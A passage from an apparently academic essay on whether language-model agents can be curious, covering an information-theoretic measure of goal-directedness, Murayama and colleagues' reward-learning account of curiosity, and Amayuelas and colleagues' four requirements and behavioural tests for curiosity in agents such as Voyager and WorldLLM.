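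The usual objection is that a huge table listing a response to every situation could behave the same way, and many people are reluctant to say that a table wants anything. This matters less in practice because no real agent could store such a table. An agent that copes with many new situations must be doing something more general, although that could still be a very flexible habit rather than a goal.

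Formal measures of goal-directedness can turn Dennett's idea into a number. One approach asks how much better we predict an agent's choices if we assume that it pursues a certain goal, with some random errors, than if we assume that it chooses at random. Suppose an agent takes the unknown option on 90% of its last turns. Random choice gives each option a probability of 1/2, while a goal of finding out can give the unknown option 0.9. The average improvement, in bits per choice, is:

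0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

An agent that always took the unknown option would score 1 for curiosity, and one that chose at random would score 0. The first agent would also score 0 for the goal of getting the most reward, because that goal predicts the wrong choice and can do no better than random guessing. The score helps compare goals, but it depends on which situations we include. "Take whatever is untried" predicts these choices as well as a desire to know does, so the measure can't separate the two until we add situations where they predict different choices.

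In *Process Account of Curiosity and Interest*, Murayama, FitzGibbon and Sakaki (2019) question whether we should look for a separate thing called curiosity at all. They treat curiosity as an everyday concept that has no scientific definition to discover. They explain information-seeking by a process of reward learning, in which gaining knowledge is rewarding and makes further information more valuable. In their account, people form the concept of curiosity from their own experience of this process.

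This account suggests a different test for artificial agents. We could answer some agents' first few questions about a subject, withhold the answers from others, and see whether the first group goes on to ask more. In an agent with fixed weights, any such effect would have to work through its memory or the text it reads. This kind of process might operate during training but not in deployment, so whether the agent is curious could depend on the stage. The account of Murayama and colleagues concerns people, though, and doesn't address whether we should call the same process curiosity in a machine.

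### The case that language models only sample

Amayuelas and colleagues set the most demanding standard. They would call an agent curious only if it (1) predicts how its environment will respond, (2) improves these predictions from what it observes, (3) chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions and (4) keeps the improvement after the observations are no longer in its text. For open-ended settings, they also require the agent to decide what to investigate.

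Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents explore by sampling from a fixed distribution and are not curious. They argue that storing experience isn't enough. The agent Voyager, for example, saves programs it has written and reuses them in later tasks, but it has no component that checks predictions about the environment, so it can't choose actions that would improve those predictions. They name some systems that come close. WorldLLM, for example, keeps a set of hypotheses written in ordinary language, revises them after seeing what happens, and chooses actions based on how badly the hypotheses predicted the results. They say it meets the first four requirements without any change to the model's weights.

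One objection is that a language model's predictions about the environment can improve as observations accumulate in the text it is given, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this kind of learning could meet the first two requirements. They reply that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions for what it will learn from them, and that it is lost when the text is removed.

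Their reply is correct, but it doesn't show that current agents fail the third requirement. A trained network may choose informative actions without any visible component for doing so, as the networks in the bandit experiments did with fixed weights. Amayuelas and colleagues recognise this possibility and limit their verdicts on particular systems to those with an explicit design. Their general claim that current language-model agents are not curious seems too strong given this possibility.

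They also propose behavioural tests for the first four requirements. To test the third, we offer an agent actions with similar value for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. This resembles the last-turn test, except that the agent gives up nothing for the information. If the actions are similar only in their immediate value, an agent with instrumental curiosity will also pass, so the test should use information that can't help later. The preference should then disappear when we switch off whatever signal inside the agent rewards learning. In an ordinary language model, we would first have to find such a signal.

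To test the fourth requirement, we clear the text the model reads and see whether its predictions stay accurate, then clear its stored notes too and see whether the predictions get worse. The island study came close to this when the researchers deleted one agent's notes on throwing, which made it much slower at landing a block on the tallest platform. They measured performance rather than predictions, but the notes had clearly preserved something the agent learned. The same agent also tested a written prediction about a throw, which is at least a sign that it met the first two requirements. The study didn't test whether the agent chose that throw because of what it expected to learn, or because people who write about throwing things usually describe an experiment next.
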